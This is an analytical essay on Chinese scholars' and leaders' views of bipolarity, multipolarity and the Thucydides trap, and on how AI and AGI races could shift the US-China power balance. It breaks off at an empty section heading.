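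Wang's definition has a drawback too. Yan and Sun (2026) explain in *The Desired Global Order from Beijing’s Perspective* that Beijing wants a security order without military alliances. Beijing presents its partnership with Russia as a model of close ties without an alliance. If a bipolar order requires two alliance systems, the world can't become bipolar while China keeps to this policy, even if China's economy and armed forces grow to twice the size of America's. Yan's account is more useful for working out who could compete for the leading position, but Wang's is probably better for predicting what Indonesia or Germany will do.

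### Multipolarity as a forecast and as a wish

China's government and most Chinese commentators expect an order with several poles. *Inflection Point 2025* (An, Da and colleagues, 2025) reviews the year for Tsinghua's Center for International Security and Strategy. In the opening essay, An Gang writes that there is broad consensus on the trend towards multipolarity. He adds that many people expect the world to pass first through a transitional phase with "bipolar" characteristics. He doesn't say how long this phase might last or which countries will become poles.

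His account of 2025 makes it hard to guess which they would be. He describes Europe as declining and anxious and Russia as caught in a war of attrition, and he thinks a clash with Pakistan significantly damaged India's strategic standing. By contrast, he sees China and the United States as the "dual core" of a new industrial revolution, with China now competing as a genuine equal. Most of this account is consistent with Yan's writing.

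The dean of the international studies institute at Fudan University (2025) wrote in a year-end review that the shock of Trump's return had sped up multipolarisation. He noted that the UN climate conference in Brazil and the G20 summit in South Africa had achieved important results without the United States, and that Europe was taking responsibility for its own security. These are signs that American influence is shrinking, but they don't show that any third country has become strong enough to be a pole.

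By Yan's 2024 figures, every other major power's economy is less than a quarter the size of China's. An economy exactly a quarter as large that gained 3 per cent on China every year would need about 23 years to reach half of China's size. A transitional phase could therefore last a generation, about as long as the "at least two more decades" that Yan gave his bipolar order in 2020. A forecast of multipolarity in 2050 may thus be compatible with a forecast of bipolarity until 2040.

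The European Union could become a third pole much sooner if it acted as a single state, because its combined economy is roughly as large as China's. Chinese scholars rarely expect this. The sixty or so Chinese texts that NKK surveyed generally describe Europe as weak and divided, and China and the United States as the two future technological superpowers, far ahead of other competitors. Some texts predict that developing countries might become great powers. Tang Shiping of Fudan University, who made a rare comprehensive forecast for the decade to 2032, expects no drastic change in the overall distribution of power. The survey left out texts that followed official statements too closely, so it may understate how common the multipolar forecast is.

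Yan replies that multipolarity is "a wish, not a reality" for every government that promotes it, including the American one, according to Sinification's *Yan Xuetong on Trump, US-China and the World in 2034 (Part 2)*. Barta24's *China’s Bipolarity Theory* quotes him as saying that people insist on multipolarity because it is "politically correct". If China spoke of bipolarity, it would be placing itself level with the United States and above everyone else, which could upset other countries. Yan also tries to make bipolarity more acceptable to them by arguing that middle powers are better off with two superpowers than with one, because they have more bargaining power.

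A forecast can be politically convenient and still be correct, so Yan's figures are a better answer to his critics than his remarks about their motives. But he is right that much official talk of multipolarity isn't really a forecast. According to Yan and Sun, Beijing wants countries to stop judging political systems by one universal standard, and wants to restore an open world economy. In March 2026 the foreign minister, Wang Yi, rejected "the logic that the world can be run by major countries". These positions concern how countries should make decisions, and a government could pursue all these aims in a world with two poles.

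Scholars at the same university also disagree about how evenly matched China and the United States are. An describes the competition as broadly balanced, while Yan and Sun write of a "substantial gap in material capabilities" between the two countries.

### Power split among chips, models and applications

In a 2025 article on AI and the Thucydides trap, Cai Cuihong divides AI into three layers and argues that no state or company leads in all of them. For the foundation layer, which consists of chip design, chip manufacturing and computing centres, she names Nvidia, Taiwan's TSMC and South Korea's Samsung. In the model layer she names OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, and the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Alibaba and ByteDance. Her examples in the application layer are TikTok and the image generator Midjourney.

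Cai argues that power is also divided among different kinds of actors. OpenAI's new models can affect international security, and once the American company Meta publishes the weights of its Llama models, research teams and even arms makers anywhere can use them. Countries also compete in several fields, including weapons, industry, ethics and culture. She concludes that no single actor can easily gain hegemony in AI, and that a blockade can't completely suppress a rival.

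This is a good argument against hegemony, in the sense of domination by one state, but a much weaker one against bipolarity, which requires only that two states be far ahead of the rest. Nine of the eleven companies and products Cai names come from the United States or China, including everything in the model and application layers. Yan could accept her whole description of the supply chain and point out that most of it belongs to his two poles.

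The exceptions are in chip-making. The Dutch company ASML has a monopoly on the most advanced lithography machines, which print circuits onto silicon, and Japan is strong in materials and equipment. ASML's monopoly gives the Netherlands leverage but hasn't kept it out of the rivalry, since the United States has restricted China's access to the machines. Cai estimates that the United States and its allies control more than 90 per cent of the supply of advanced chip-making equipment. The spread of chip-making across several countries therefore mostly helps the United States, and it casts more doubt on China's standing as an independent pole than on America's.

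Europe has a better claim to the top rank in rule-making. Cai names the United States, the European Union and China as the three main competitors over AI standards and law. But the EU has only 4.8 per cent of the world's advanced AI compute, according to Federal Reserve figures she cites. Yan ranks states by overall strength, so he would not count a power strong mainly in regulation as a pole. A scholar who thought standards mattered more than compute could reasonably disagree.

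The role of companies in AI raises the question of whether states are the right unit to count. According to CFR's *The AI Balance of Power*, the US government invested about $3.3 billion in non-defence AI research and development in the 2025 fiscal year, while private AI investment in the United States exceeded $109 billion in 2024, about 33 times as much. Governments now have to bargain with companies for capabilities they might once have built themselves.

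But these companies still have to obey governments, so they are not poles in their own right. Cai notes that after 2022 American rules stopped Nvidia from selling its most advanced chips to China, so the company designed weaker versions for Chinese customers.

Open-source communities are harder to fit into Yan's account. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, neither Washington nor Beijing can take them back or decide who improves them. This limits how much control either power can gain over countries that use its technology, although it doesn't create a third pole.

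### One pole after AGI

AGI could also undermine the two-pole account by putting the United States ahead of China. In 2024 Gao Qiqi, of East China University of Political Science and Law in Shanghai, argued that the two countries had maintained an "asymmetric balance" in AI for some time and that general-purpose models would upset it. He expects the United States to stop the resulting productivity gains from spreading abroad through its "small yard, high fence" policy, which places strict controls on selected technologies. He also expects it to use its lead for political purposes, including trying to overthrow other governments by manipulating public opinion.

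An Gang made a similar suggestion at the end of 2025, noting an expectation that AGI might arrive within five to ten years and comparing the race to a 100-metre sprint whose winners will become the dominant suppliers of products, services and values. Cai thinks a lead in AI can compound because advantages in compute, data and model design reinforce one another. She also thinks shifts of power that used to take decades may now take a few years. These views are hard to reconcile with her claim that nobody can easily concentrate power over AI. If a country with much better models could use them to design better chips and chip-making machines, its lead in models would spread to the other layers.

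Whether two poles would survive depends largely on how quickly the second country can copy the first. Kritik Bakış's *Geopolitics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that some people expect rivals to copy each breakthrough quickly, while others expect catching up to become slower and more expensive, which would give the first country a lasting advantage.

A hypothetical example shows how much the gap between the two countries depends on whether the follower can keep copying the leader. Suppose the capability of the best AI doubles every year and the second country is always six months behind. The leader's AI is then about 1.4 times as capable as the follower's, and that ratio holds for as long as the follower can copy each advance within six months. Then suppose the leader's AI starts to speed up its own research, so that its capability doubles every six months, while the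 follower can't copy the new methods and still needs a year to double. After two years, the leader's capability has grown sixteenfold and the follower's fourfold, which raises the ratio from 1.4 to about 5.7. The ratio will keep rising until the follower finds a way to speed up too.

Yan's two-pole order depends on technology spreading quickly between the United States and China but much more slowly to everyone else. If every middle-sized country could reproduce the best models and run them on a large scale, there would be many AI powers. Open weights make it easy to obtain a good model, but running it for millions of users takes a great many chips, and most of those are in the United States and China.

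Recent evidence suggests that AI capability has spread quickly between the United States and China. *Frontier Model Gap Is Only 2.7 Per Cent*, by Shen and Dong (2026) of Renmin University, describes the two countries as now running side by side. But small differences in scores can be misleading. If one model answers 97 out of 100 questions correctly and another answers 94, the gap is three points, but the second model makes twice as many mistakes. The 2.7 per cent figure also reflects how well Chinese companies have kept up with models that American companies sell to the public. It doesn't show that they could keep up with a system that its owner kept secret and used mainly for its own research.

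Even a large lead in AGI would not automatically change the number of poles. *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), a study by the Washington think tank CNAS, argues that a state would still have to turn AGI into wealth, power and influence, and that this might sometimes be unworkable or cost more than other methods. It also recommends that Washington prepare to reverse-engineer or steal AGI technology if China gets it first. Beijing could prepare to do the same, so espionage might spread a breakthrough that its owner refused to share.

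Yan's formula for national power multiplies the sum of a country's military, economic and cultural power by its political power. This suggests one reply to the idea of a single winner, which is that bad leadership could cancel the gains from AGI. If AGI doubled the sum for America while bad leadership halved its political power, its total power would not change. But if AGI multiplied the sum by ten, political power would have to fall by nine-tenths to cancel the gain. Leadership can therefore offset a moderate technological lead much more easily than an enormous one.

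Yan could also reply that China would still have nuclear weapons, which he credits with preventing a direct war. This reply is stronger because China would not need equal AI to threaten retaliation, but it may not hold indefinitely. In Xiao, Sun and colleagues (2026), *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S.*, Qi Haotian warns that AI could help the stronger side find and strike the other's deterrent forces.

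### Lu Chuanying's comparison of the paths to AGI

In the same Tsinghua collection, Lu Chuanying compares the American and Chinese approaches to AGI. He calls the American one "model-centric", with AGI as the ultimate goal and resources concentrated on making models more capable. The government supplies plans, basic research funding and safety rules, and a few large companies do most of the technical work. Lu cites the Stargate computing project and the Genesis Mission of November 2025, which brought advanced models into national research on energy, materials and the life sciences.

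He calls China's approach a "general-purpose infrastructure path". He notes that China's strategic documents don't explicitly use the concept of AGI. The state builds computing networks, opens up places where companies can apply AI, and coordinates government departments to spread the technology through the economy. China's January 2026 plan for AI in manufacturing is an example.

Lu thinks the American path is better at producing breakthroughs in the short run but could lock the country into a technical route that stalls. China's path, in his view, is more stable but harder to coordinate, and nobody can predict when it will produce a breakthrough. He does not rank one above the other and considers each a rational choice given the country's institutions and stage of development.

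Lu's comparison bears on polarity, though he doesn't apply it that way. If companies can reach AGI soon by building ever larger models, the American path has the advantage, and the danger of a single pole is greater. If progress is slower, a country that has spread AI through its factories and hospitals may gain more from each improvement. Lu leans towards expecting slower progress. At the Shanghai Forum in May 2026, he called the usual timelines for AGI overly optimistic (Lu 2026, *China-US AGI Development Should Not Be Framed as a Simple Binary Opposition*).

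Di Dongsheng is more dismissive. In *China's AI Strategy*, he compares Americans' pursuit of AI to the Daoists' pursuit of immortality, waiting for a sudden moment of enlightenment that may never come. He thinks AI may keep getting closer to superintelligence without ever reaching it. He compares Chinese AI to an experienced craftsman who keeps getting better at particular jobs. In *The AI Superpower Rivalry*, Chen Dingding and co-authors Chen and Huang also expect many specialised systems instead of one dominant design, which would make it harder for one breakthrough to decide everything.

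However, the contrast between American dreamers and Chinese craftsmen is too simple, because some leading Chinese companies also pursue AGI. The newsletter High Capacity quotes Zhipu's chief executive as saying that the company's original goal was to explore what AGI ultimately is. Moonshot's founder said he named the company after its mission to reach AGI, and Alibaba's chief executive gave a 25-minute presentation on the path to AGI and superintelligence. Lu's account describes the Chinese government's priorities better than the ambitions of China's leading companies. CNAS finds that AGI is becoming a higher priority for Beijing, although it does not guide China's AI community the way it guides Silicon Valley. If Chinese companies are pursuing the same breakthrough, the United States is less likely to be the only country to achieve it.

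### The contest for third countries

The objections of Wang and the multipolarists, and Cai's point about open models, can be tested by looking at the AI that other countries use. Di accepts Yan's ranking, which puts the United States slightly ahead of China and the rest far behind. In September 2025 he proposed that China win over the countries in between by "encircling the cities from the countryside". The phrase comes from Mao Zedong, who built up strength in rural areas before taking on the cities.

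Di wants Beijing to use subsidies, financial support and diplomatic pressure to persuade as many countries as possible to adopt Chinese AI. He recommends a "land-grabbing" mentality in the early stages, in which China secures markets at the lowest possible cost and accepts losses if necessary. Open models are central to the plan because they weaken American companies' hopes of a monopoly and let other countries "hitch a free ride". He expects low prices to win markets for Chinese AI, as they once did for Chinese manufactured goods.

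Parts of this plan conflict. Di praises Chinese AI companies for earning money from customers and predicts that America's AI bubble will burst because its companies aren't profitable enough, yet he recommends that China sell AI at a loss. He also argues that supremacy will depend partly on capturing the data of billions of people. But a company in Kenya that downloads an open model and runs it on its own computers doesn't have to send any data to China. To collect data, Chinese companies would need people to use services that the companies run, and foreign governments could restrict those more easily than downloaded models.

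In a speech presented in Sinification's *China's AI Moment*, Di called competition over the global market for large models a contest for dominance over "global political ideology". Yan thinks ideology has become much less important. If a country adopted a Chinese model, Di would see a move towards China's way of thinking, while Yan would look at the country's position on security and technical standards.

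Worldwide market shares can't show whether blocs are forming. If Chinese systems accounted for 40 per cent of AI use across 100 countries of equal size, and American systems for 60 per cent, every country might use both in those proportions, or 40 countries might use only Chinese systems and 60 only American ones. The worldwide figures would be the same, but only the second case would have two blocs. Researchers therefore need figures for each country, with suppliers from outside China and the United States counted separately.

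| Pattern of AI use outside the United States and China | Number of leading suppliers | Blocs |
|---|---|---|
| Most countries use American and Chinese systems together | Two | None |
| Most countries use systems from only one of the two | Two | Two |
| Many countries rely on European, Indian or other systems | Three or more | Depends on who shares with whom |
| Nearly all countries rely on systems from one superpower | One | None, or one very large one |

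The first pattern would support Wang's description, and Yan could still claim there are two poles. The third would best support those who expect multipolarity, although a leading AI supplier would also need economic and military strength to become a pole. The AI market might follow the fourth pattern if AGI gave one country a lasting lead.

Analysts would also need to know how people use the technology. A software company can try a free Chinese model one week and replace it the next, but a government that has built its tax system or cyber defences around one supplier's chips and computing services would find it much harder to leave. Downloads measure casual use better than this kind of dependence, so a high download count could exaggerate China's influence.

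The order of alignment and adoption also matters. If most countries choose their AI supplier as Yan expects Japan to, their choices reflect alliances that exist for other reasons. Di's strategy would have worked only if countries adopted Chinese AI because it was cheap and then moved closer to China on other matters.

Both superpowers could push countries towards the second pattern. Rebecca Arcesati, an analyst at MERICS who introduced the translation of Di's essay, notes that Washington has shifted from tightening export controls on compute to promoting American AI abroad. She wonders whether this might inadvertently help the Chinese competition it is meant to contain. According to Guancha's *The Evolution of U.S. Technology Policy toward China* (2026), the second Trump administration has reportedly considered banning Chinese large models outright. A ban inside the United States would still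 leave other countries free to use both American and Chinese models. Remaining multi-aligned would become much harder if Washington refused to supply chips to countries that used Chinese models, or if Beijing attached similar conditions to its cheap AI.

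## What Chinese scholars and leaders say about the Thucydides trap

Two countries can be far stronger than all others without going to war with each other. Most Chinese scholars who write about Graham Allison's Thucydides trap think China and the United States can avoid it, though their agreement partly reflects the government's position. Huang Shen-wei found that mainland scholars elaborated on a framework supplied by official statements (*How do the Chinese Government and the Academics View the “Sino-US Thucydides Trap” Argument?*, master's thesis, National Chengchi University, Taiwan, 2021). However, the scholars' reasons for thinking the trap can be avoided vary a good deal.

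### Athens, Sparta and the choice of cases

Some Chinese historians object to the way Western writers use ancient Greece. Bai Chunxiao of Anhui Normal University argues in *The Discourse Construction of the Rivalry between Athens and Sparta since the 20th Century* (2024) that during the Cold War these writers reduced Greek history to a contest between two poles, either a rising Athens against an established Sparta or a democratic Athens against an authoritarian Sparta. Some compared the United States to Sparta and others to Athens, and Bai thinks both comparisons served American hegemony.

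That may explain why the story became popular, but it doesn't show that the story is wrong. In *“Thucydides Statement” or “Thucydides Trap”* (2020), Yang Chenzhen of Peking University points out that historians who study the years before the Peloponnesian War in detail often disagree with Thucydides, and tend to see the outbreak as an accident that grew out of small events. International relations scholars mostly accept his explanation and build on it. This is a more serious problem for the trap, because if the historians are right, the war that gave it its name is a poor example of it, though Allison would still have his sixteen modern cases.

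Chinese critics sometimes misread Thucydides too. Cai Cuihong's *The “Thucydides Trap” Discourse in China-US Relations* (2016) and Peng Guangqian's *Can China and the United States Transcend the “Thucydides Trap”?* (2014) both credit him with Allison's generalisation that a new great power's rise usually leads to war with the old one, though Thucydides was explaining only one war.

Yasheng Huang, a Chinese-born economist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, classified the modern cases by type of government in *The Trap of the “Thucydides Trap”* (2026). The two pairs of democracies stayed at peace, and every war involved at least one autocracy. He concluded that the pattern has little to do with shifts in power.

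But Huang counts thirteen wars where Allison counts twelve. His peaceful cases leave out the Cold War, in which a democracy and a dictatorship avoided fighting each other directly for four decades. That pair resembles the United States and China more closely than any other, so omitting it makes the outlook seem worse than it is. Two pairs of democracies are also too few to establish a rule.

### Fatalism, trade and nuclear weapons

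Other critics complain that the trap turns a tendency into a law. In December 2017 the *People's Daily*, the Communist Party's main newspaper, gave a full page to three articles on dispelling the "myth" of the trap. *Xi Jinping on the Thucydides Trap* (Zichen Wang, 2024) presents extracts in English. Huang Ping, of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, wrote that Western scholars were expressing an opinion, not "an iron law of international relations", though he thought the idea was a useful reminder to prepare for trouble. Ye Zicheng of Peking University called the iron-law version short-sighted and one-dimensional. Wang Yiwei of Renmin University thought China and the United States had "a thousand reasons to cooperate" because they shared an interest in solving global problems.

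This criticism mostly doesn't apply to Allison, who lists four rivalries that ended peacefully. It is a fairer criticism of commentators who treat war as inevitable. In a Chinese review, *On the “Thucydides Trap”*, Zhou Wenxing found Allison's book less pessimistic than its title. He recalls that in 2013 Allison wrote about how Xi Jinping's proposed "new model of major-country relations" might help China and the United States escape the trap.

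Peng and Cai argue that conditions have changed since most of Allison's cases. Peng, a major general in the Chinese army, stressed economic interdependence. Americans might fear losing their dominance, he wrote, but they were also counting on China's huge market to help them out of an economic crisis. Cai lists more changes, including stronger collective security arrangements, memories of past wars, shared interests in global governance, and nuclear deterrence. She adds that digital communications make diplomacy more transparent and crises easier to prevent.

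Trade has turned out to be a weaker restraint than Peng expected. He wrote before the trade wars of 2018 and 2025, in which Washington was willing to damage the commercial ties he thought would restrain it. Britain and Germany also traded heavily with each other before going to war in 1914. Nuclear deterrence is a better argument because it depends on fear of retaliation rather than goodwill, although most of the evidence for it comes from a single rivalry, the Cold War.

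Nuclear weapons and trade can also work against each other as restraints. In his 2018 interview with Cankao Xiaoxi, Yan Xuetong predicted that great powers would use economic sanctions more often because nuclear weapons prevented them from fighting directly. If he is right, nuclear weapons make war less likely but put more strain on the trade that Peng saw as a restraint.

### Liu Xiaoyuan's paradox of globalisation

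In *The End of the Cold War and the Paradox of Globalisation* (2025), the historian Liu Xiaoyuan rejects the idea that China and the United States face an inevitable Thucydides trap or are in a new Cold War. He sees their quarrel as one instance of a much larger paradox. Technology and globalisation make people increasingly dependent on one another, but human feelings and institutions change far more slowly, so in his view growing interdependence makes the world more dangerous.

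Liu describes China and the United States as "others" who are drawing ever closer. Their relations began with a little trade in the eighteenth century and gradually grew to include religion, diplomacy, migration, finance and human rights. Even hostility drew them together. During the Cold War each government looked for the other's weak points, so they argued over America's racial divisions and China's treatment of its ethnic minorities. Liu thinks today's trade war and talk of decoupling show how deeply the two countries depend on each other. Yet each still regards the other's culture and values as alien.

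His most original argument concerns Japan's attack on the United States in 1941, one of Allison's twelve wars. The historian Akira Iriye held that Japan and America no longer had a cultural conflict after Japan's modernisation, so their war was purely about power. Liu argues instead that Japan went to war because it had learned Western statecraft too well. It built a colonial empire as the European powers had. It learned from the First World War that America's strength was economic, so it invaded its neighbours to gain an independent economic base. It also tried to copy the Monroe Doctrine, by which the United States claimed a special position in the Americas. Liu concludes that China and the United States may be safer if they remain different.

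This is a reasonable warning against applying Allison's cases to China without asking what the governments involved believed, but it doesn't show that Western statecraft caused the wars. Liu himself mentions the Chinese states of the Spring and Autumn and Warring States periods, which had no Western example to follow and fought many wars of conquest over more than five centuries, until only one state remained.

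Liu proposes a remedy from Henry Kissinger, the former US secretary of state, who recommended "co-evolution", in which the United States and China develop side by side and neither tries to remake the other. Liu's own diagnosis requires institutions to catch up with technology, but he doesn't explain how governments would make this happen.

### Yan's case that near-equality is safer

Yan's argument differs from all of these. In power transition theory, the risk of war is greatest when two powers are nearly equal, but Yan thinks the narrower gap he expects by 2035 will make war less likely. He gives his reasons in the January 2026 summary that Jia presents in English.

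The first is deterrence. As the gap in the quantity and quality of weapons narrows, each side has more to fear from the other and becomes more careful. Yan still predicts an intense arms race, because rivals that are close in strength have the greatest incentive to seek an advantage. But he thinks the race will make both governments worry more about war and focus their military talks on preventing it. He expects those talks to remain limited to senior officers.

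Yan also expects the two countries' strategies to become more alike. When one side is much stronger, it tends to look for a quick victory, while the weaker side tries to prolong the struggle. Rivals of similar strength respond in kind. Yan says Donald Trump did not expect China to retaliate so firmly when he began another trade war in 2025. Yan thinks that by 2035 the two governments will have similar methods and aims, so each will understand the other better and be less likely to start a war through misunderstanding.

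Finally, Yan thinks a smaller power gap would discourage economic bullying. He accuses Trump of "gangster-style extortion" that could turn an economic conflict into a military one, and says Trump dares to do this because the United States is still much stronger than China. He thinks a later president facing a more equal China would have to return to managed competition. In Yan's account, the present is therefore riskier than the coming period of near-equality.

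An example shows where Yan and the power transition theorists disagree. Suppose a government would gain 100 from winning a war and lose 60 by fighting it, whatever the result. With a 90 per cent chance of winning, it would gain 30 on average. With a 50 per cent chance, it would lose 10 on average, so near-equality deters it, as Yan says. But if its chance is 90 per cent today and it expects only 50 per cent in ten years, it has a reason to fight now. Yan describes the end of the transition, when the two powers are nearly equal, but the danger may be greatest earlier.

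If nuclear weapons raise the loss from war from 60 to 1,000, war is a terrible choice whatever the odds of winning, and the gap in power hardly matters. Near-equality would then matter most in smaller confrontations, such as a clash at sea, that governments think they can keep from becoming nuclear.

### The Soviet comparison and the Trump years

Yan's main historical evidence is the Cold War. He says war between the United States and the Soviet Union was more likely in the early years, and that the risk fell once they reached a rough strategic balance. The timing of the major crises mostly fits his claim. The Berlin blockade of 1948, the Korean War and the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 all came while the United States had a large nuclear lead. The Soviet Union reached rough nuclear parity around 1970, and no later crisis was as dangerous as the one over Cuba.

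There were still serious scares. In 1973 the United States put its forces, including nuclear ones, on higher alert during a war between Israel and its Arab neighbours. In 1983 a NATO exercise alarmed Soviet commanders. The superpowers also supported opposite sides in Angola and Afghanistan when their nuclear forces were about equal. That equality may have made a direct war between them less likely without making their rivalry much less violent for other countries.

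Besides reaching parity, Washington and Moscow had by then set up a hotline after the Cuban crisis and signed arms control treaties. In 1971 the four powers that had occupied Germany reached an agreement on Berlin, the most dangerous point of contact in Europe. Taiwan has no comparable settlement. In 2018 Yan told Cankao Xiaoxi that Taiwanese separatism might be China's greatest external risk over the following decade, and that it required an effective control mechanism. A more equal balance of forces wouldn't provide one by itself, and it might make a war over Taiwan more likely if Beijing became more confident of winning.

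The Cold War comparison is also a poor test of power transition theory. The Soviet Union matched the United States in nuclear weapons but never came close to overtaking its economy, whereas Yan expects China to narrow the gap in comprehensive national power. Chinese-language historians see other differences. *Seeing the Present through History* (2020), an article in the Hong Kong journal *Twenty-First Century*, contrasts the separate economic systems of the two Cold War rivals with the closely connected Chinese and American economies. Liu adds that the result of today's rivalry would not decide whether either country's social system survives. Lower stakes would make Yan's forecast more plausible whether or not the two countries were equal.

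He claims that similar strategies prevent misunderstanding, but they are reassuring only if they are cautious. In 1914, the general staffs of Germany, France and Russia all planned early offensives. Each understood the others' plans well enough to fear being late, which made the crisis harder to stop. Liu's account of Japan also counts against the claim, since he thinks imitation helped cause Japan's war.

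Yan's claim that Trump's conduct is dangerous is better supported than his claim that the power gap explains it. The gap was wider under earlier presidents, who did not treat China the same way. In 2018 Yan blamed Trump's unpredictability on his habit of making decisions almost alone. That explanation fits Yan's theory of political leadership better, and if it is correct, a reckless president could be just as dangerous in 2035.

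Events in 2026 also complicate Yan's timetable. Trump and Xi met in Beijing in May, in Washington in September and in Shenzhen in November, where Xi said that relations had been generally stable. So relations improved while the gap in power was, by Yan's account, still large. China's firm retaliation in 2025 may have helped, as Yan would expect. But that would suggest that a country can deter economic pressure by threatening to restrict a few important supplies, long before it matches its rival in overall power.

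### Xi Jinping's changing words

Xi has used the phrase publicly since at least January 2014, when he told the *WorldPost*, an American online publication, that "we all need to work together to avoid the Thucydides trap". He sounded more dismissive in Seattle in September 2015. "There is no such thing as the so-called Thucydides trap in the world," he said, but added that major countries that kept miscalculating "might create such traps for themselves".

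Chinese officials continued to reject the idea for several years. As late as 2022, a government spokesman said China had "never believed in the so-called Thucydides Trap", according to *Why China Weaponized the Thucydides Trap* (Smith and Zhang, 2026). In October 2023 Xi was milder, telling a group of American senators led by Chuck Schumer that the trap "is not inevitable" and that the planet was "vast enough" for both countries to develop. The official account of Xi's meeting with American business leaders and scholars in March 2024 contains the same sentence, attributed to an unnamed visitor. Zichen Wang infers that the visitor was Allison, the only one who wasn't a businessman. In a December 2024 interview with the Chinese People's Institute of Foreign Affairs, Allison said his hosts had invited him to speak for five minutes.

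On 14 May 2026, Xi asked Trump whether China and the United States could "overcome the Thucydides Trap" and create a new paradigm of relations between major countries. The English wording comes from the Chinese Foreign Ministry's *President Xi Jinping Holds Talks with U.S. President Donald J. Trump* (2026), and the interpreter's words in Senate Democrats' *TRANSCRIPT* (2026) are almost the same. In his reply, Trump praised Xi, the welcoming ceremony and the American business delegation, and did not mention the trap.

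At the White House on 24 September, Xi answered his own question by saying, "The Thucydides Trap can be overcome," in the English version of Xinhua's *Full text* (2026). He had just called for regular military dialogue and better crisis communication, and had compared healthy competition to a race rather than a wrestling match. The Chinese text puts the name of the trap in quotation marks, which gives him some distance from it, but the verb, *kuayue*, means to step across. This implies that the trap exists, so Xi conceded more here than in his denial in Seattle.

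Xinhua's account of the next meeting, *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), does not include the phrase. Xi spoke in Shenzhen on 19 November of a "constructive China-U.S. relationship of strategic stability". He had introduced this formula in May, defining it as cooperation first, competition within limits, manageable differences and a lasting peace. The two governments agreed to draw up an action plan for it.

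### Has Beijing weaponised the trap?

Jeff Smith and Allen Zhang of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank in Washington, call Xi's change of tone an "about-face". They suggest that Xi now talks about the trap both to remind everyone that China is the rising power and to imply that an anxious United States is mainly to blame for the tension. They think Beijing hopes to make Washington responsible for keeping the peace. If Americans accepted that responsibility, they would be under pressure to make concessions whenever a dispute became dangerous.

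Smith and Zhang think this gets the causes wrong. They attribute American tariffs, sanctions and export controls to China's coercion, espionage and territorial claims, not to jealousy of its growth. They compare China with India, which has a larger population, is now growing faster and will soon have the world's third-largest armed forces, yet alarms other countries far less. The comparison is good evidence that conduct matters, but it doesn't rule out power as a cause, because India's economy is still much smaller than China's and India isn't close to displacing the United States.

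Miles Yu, of the Hudson Institute, another Washington think tank, goes further in *The Folly of the Thucydides Trap*. He thinks the idea appeals to Xi because Marxism-Leninism teaches that capitalism must collapse, and because an inevitable conflict would excuse Chinese aggression. This fits poorly with Xi's statements that the trap doesn't exist, that it isn't inevitable and that the two countries can overcome it. Yu also shares some of the Chinese critics' objections, including that Allison ignores nuclear deterrence and treats Thucydides' account as a law.

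After the September speech, Michael McFaul, a former American ambassador to Russia, wrote that Xi uses the phrase to mean that China is rising and the United States is declining, as Hilden reported in *Trump labeled 'weird' as Xi delivers blunt warning right to his face*. McFaul thought it strange that Trump let the remark pass. The theory requires a rising power and a ruling one, so that implication is hard to avoid, but it is in tension with Xi's assurance to Joe Biden in 2023 that China had no plan to surpass or unseat the United States.

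Two years before the Beijing summit, Zichen Wang argued that Xi had consistently rejected the idea of the trap. Wang thought Chinese leaders met Allison for "damage control", because they feared his theory would persuade Americans that conflict with China was likely. He disclosed that he worked for a Beijing think tank that had just published a book of conversations with Allison.

Wang is right that Xi has always said the two countries can avoid war. The 2014 remark also weakens the charge that Xi reversed himself, because he was urging people to avoid the trap before he denied that it existed. But Wang's account fits 2026 less well. If Xi only wanted to limit the damage from Allison's theory, he had little reason to raise it himself at the start of the year's most closely watched meeting, and again at the White House.

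Beijing most clearly wanted a concession on Taiwan in May. In the talks that followed his question about the trap, Xi warned that mishandling Taiwan could lead to "clashes and even conflicts". A $14 billion American arms sale to the island was awaiting Trump's decision, and Trump told reporters on the way home that he had made no commitment either way, according to the Council on Foreign Relations. Its China specialist Rush Doshi thought Xi wanted to "lock in a 'truce'". In Shenzhen, Xi again told the United States to "do the right thing" on Taiwan, but this time the Chinese account did not mention Thucydides. Trump replied that his country did not support Taiwan independence, which was also the position of earlier American governments.

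## How AI could sharpen or soften the Thucydides trap

In 2016 Cai Cuihong thought digital communications would help China and the United States avoid the Thucydides trap. Her view of AI is more mixed. In *Beyond the Thucydides Trap*, Cai (2025) argues that AI strengthens several old causes of great-power conflict but also ties the rivals together in ways that restrain them. She concludes that AI has to some extent taken the two countries beyond the trap.

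Part of that conclusion is easy to reach because Cai treats the trap as a claim that war is structurally inevitable, which Graham Allison doesn't claim. It is harder to say whether AI raises or lowers the odds of war. Her article helps because it describes separate mechanisms for each effect, which readers can check one at a time.

### Empowerment and disruption

Cai uses "empowerment" for the ways AI makes states better at things they have always competed over. In war, AI helps states sort intelligence and choose targets faster. Her example is Project Maven, which the US Defense Department began in 2017 to analyse satellite images with machine learning. It gradually raised the number of targets identified per hour from about 30 to 80. The US government's AI-related contracts grew in value from about $355 million in 2022 to about $4.6 billion by August 2023. In the economy, computing power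 has become a strategic resource comparable to oil and steel. Governments can also use AI to notice an epidemic, a downturn or growing unrest sooner than with surveys and official statistics.

She uses "disruption" to mean the ways AI upsets the system in which states compete. Faked videos and automated propaganda let one country divide another without using force, which makes it harder to say when a war has begun. Companies take on work that governments used to do. In 2025 the US Army signed a contract worth up to $10 billion with Palantir, an American data-analysis company, and commercial satellite and cloud-computing firms have been deeply involved in the war in Ukraine. Rival states also come to depend on the same supply chains, face the same dangers and use the same research.

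Whether AI raises or eases tensions depends more on the mechanism than on whether it is labelled empowerment or disruption. Empowerment through better forecasting could prevent a panic, while disruption through propaganda that blurs the line between peace and war could cause one.

### Faster shifts of power

Cai expects AI to speed up power transitions, because a lead in AI compounds and spreads quickly from language models to other fields such as drones, drug design, finance and logistics. A rising state could therefore close in a few years a gap that once took decades. The established state knows this, so it is alarmed by each technical advance. Cai thinks this is why Washington restricted sales of advanced chips, chip-design software and lithography machines to China.

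Her best evidence is that the gap between the best American and Chinese models on major tests fell from double digits in 2023 to almost nothing by the end of 2024, according to the Stanford University report she cites. Other figures moved less. American private investment in AI in 2024 was still nearly twelve times China's, and American institutions produced 40 notable models that year, while Chinese institutions produced 15. Model scores can change in months, but national power also depends on reorganising factories, hospitals and armies around a new technology, which takes much longer.

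A faster transition also isn't necessarily more dangerous. In power transition theory, the danger lasts as long as a dissatisfied challenger is close behind the leader. If AI shortened that period from thirty years to five, there would be fewer years when a war could start, but governments would also have less time to work out rules and get used to each other's new position. Cai considers only the second effect.

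### Countable warheads and opaque models

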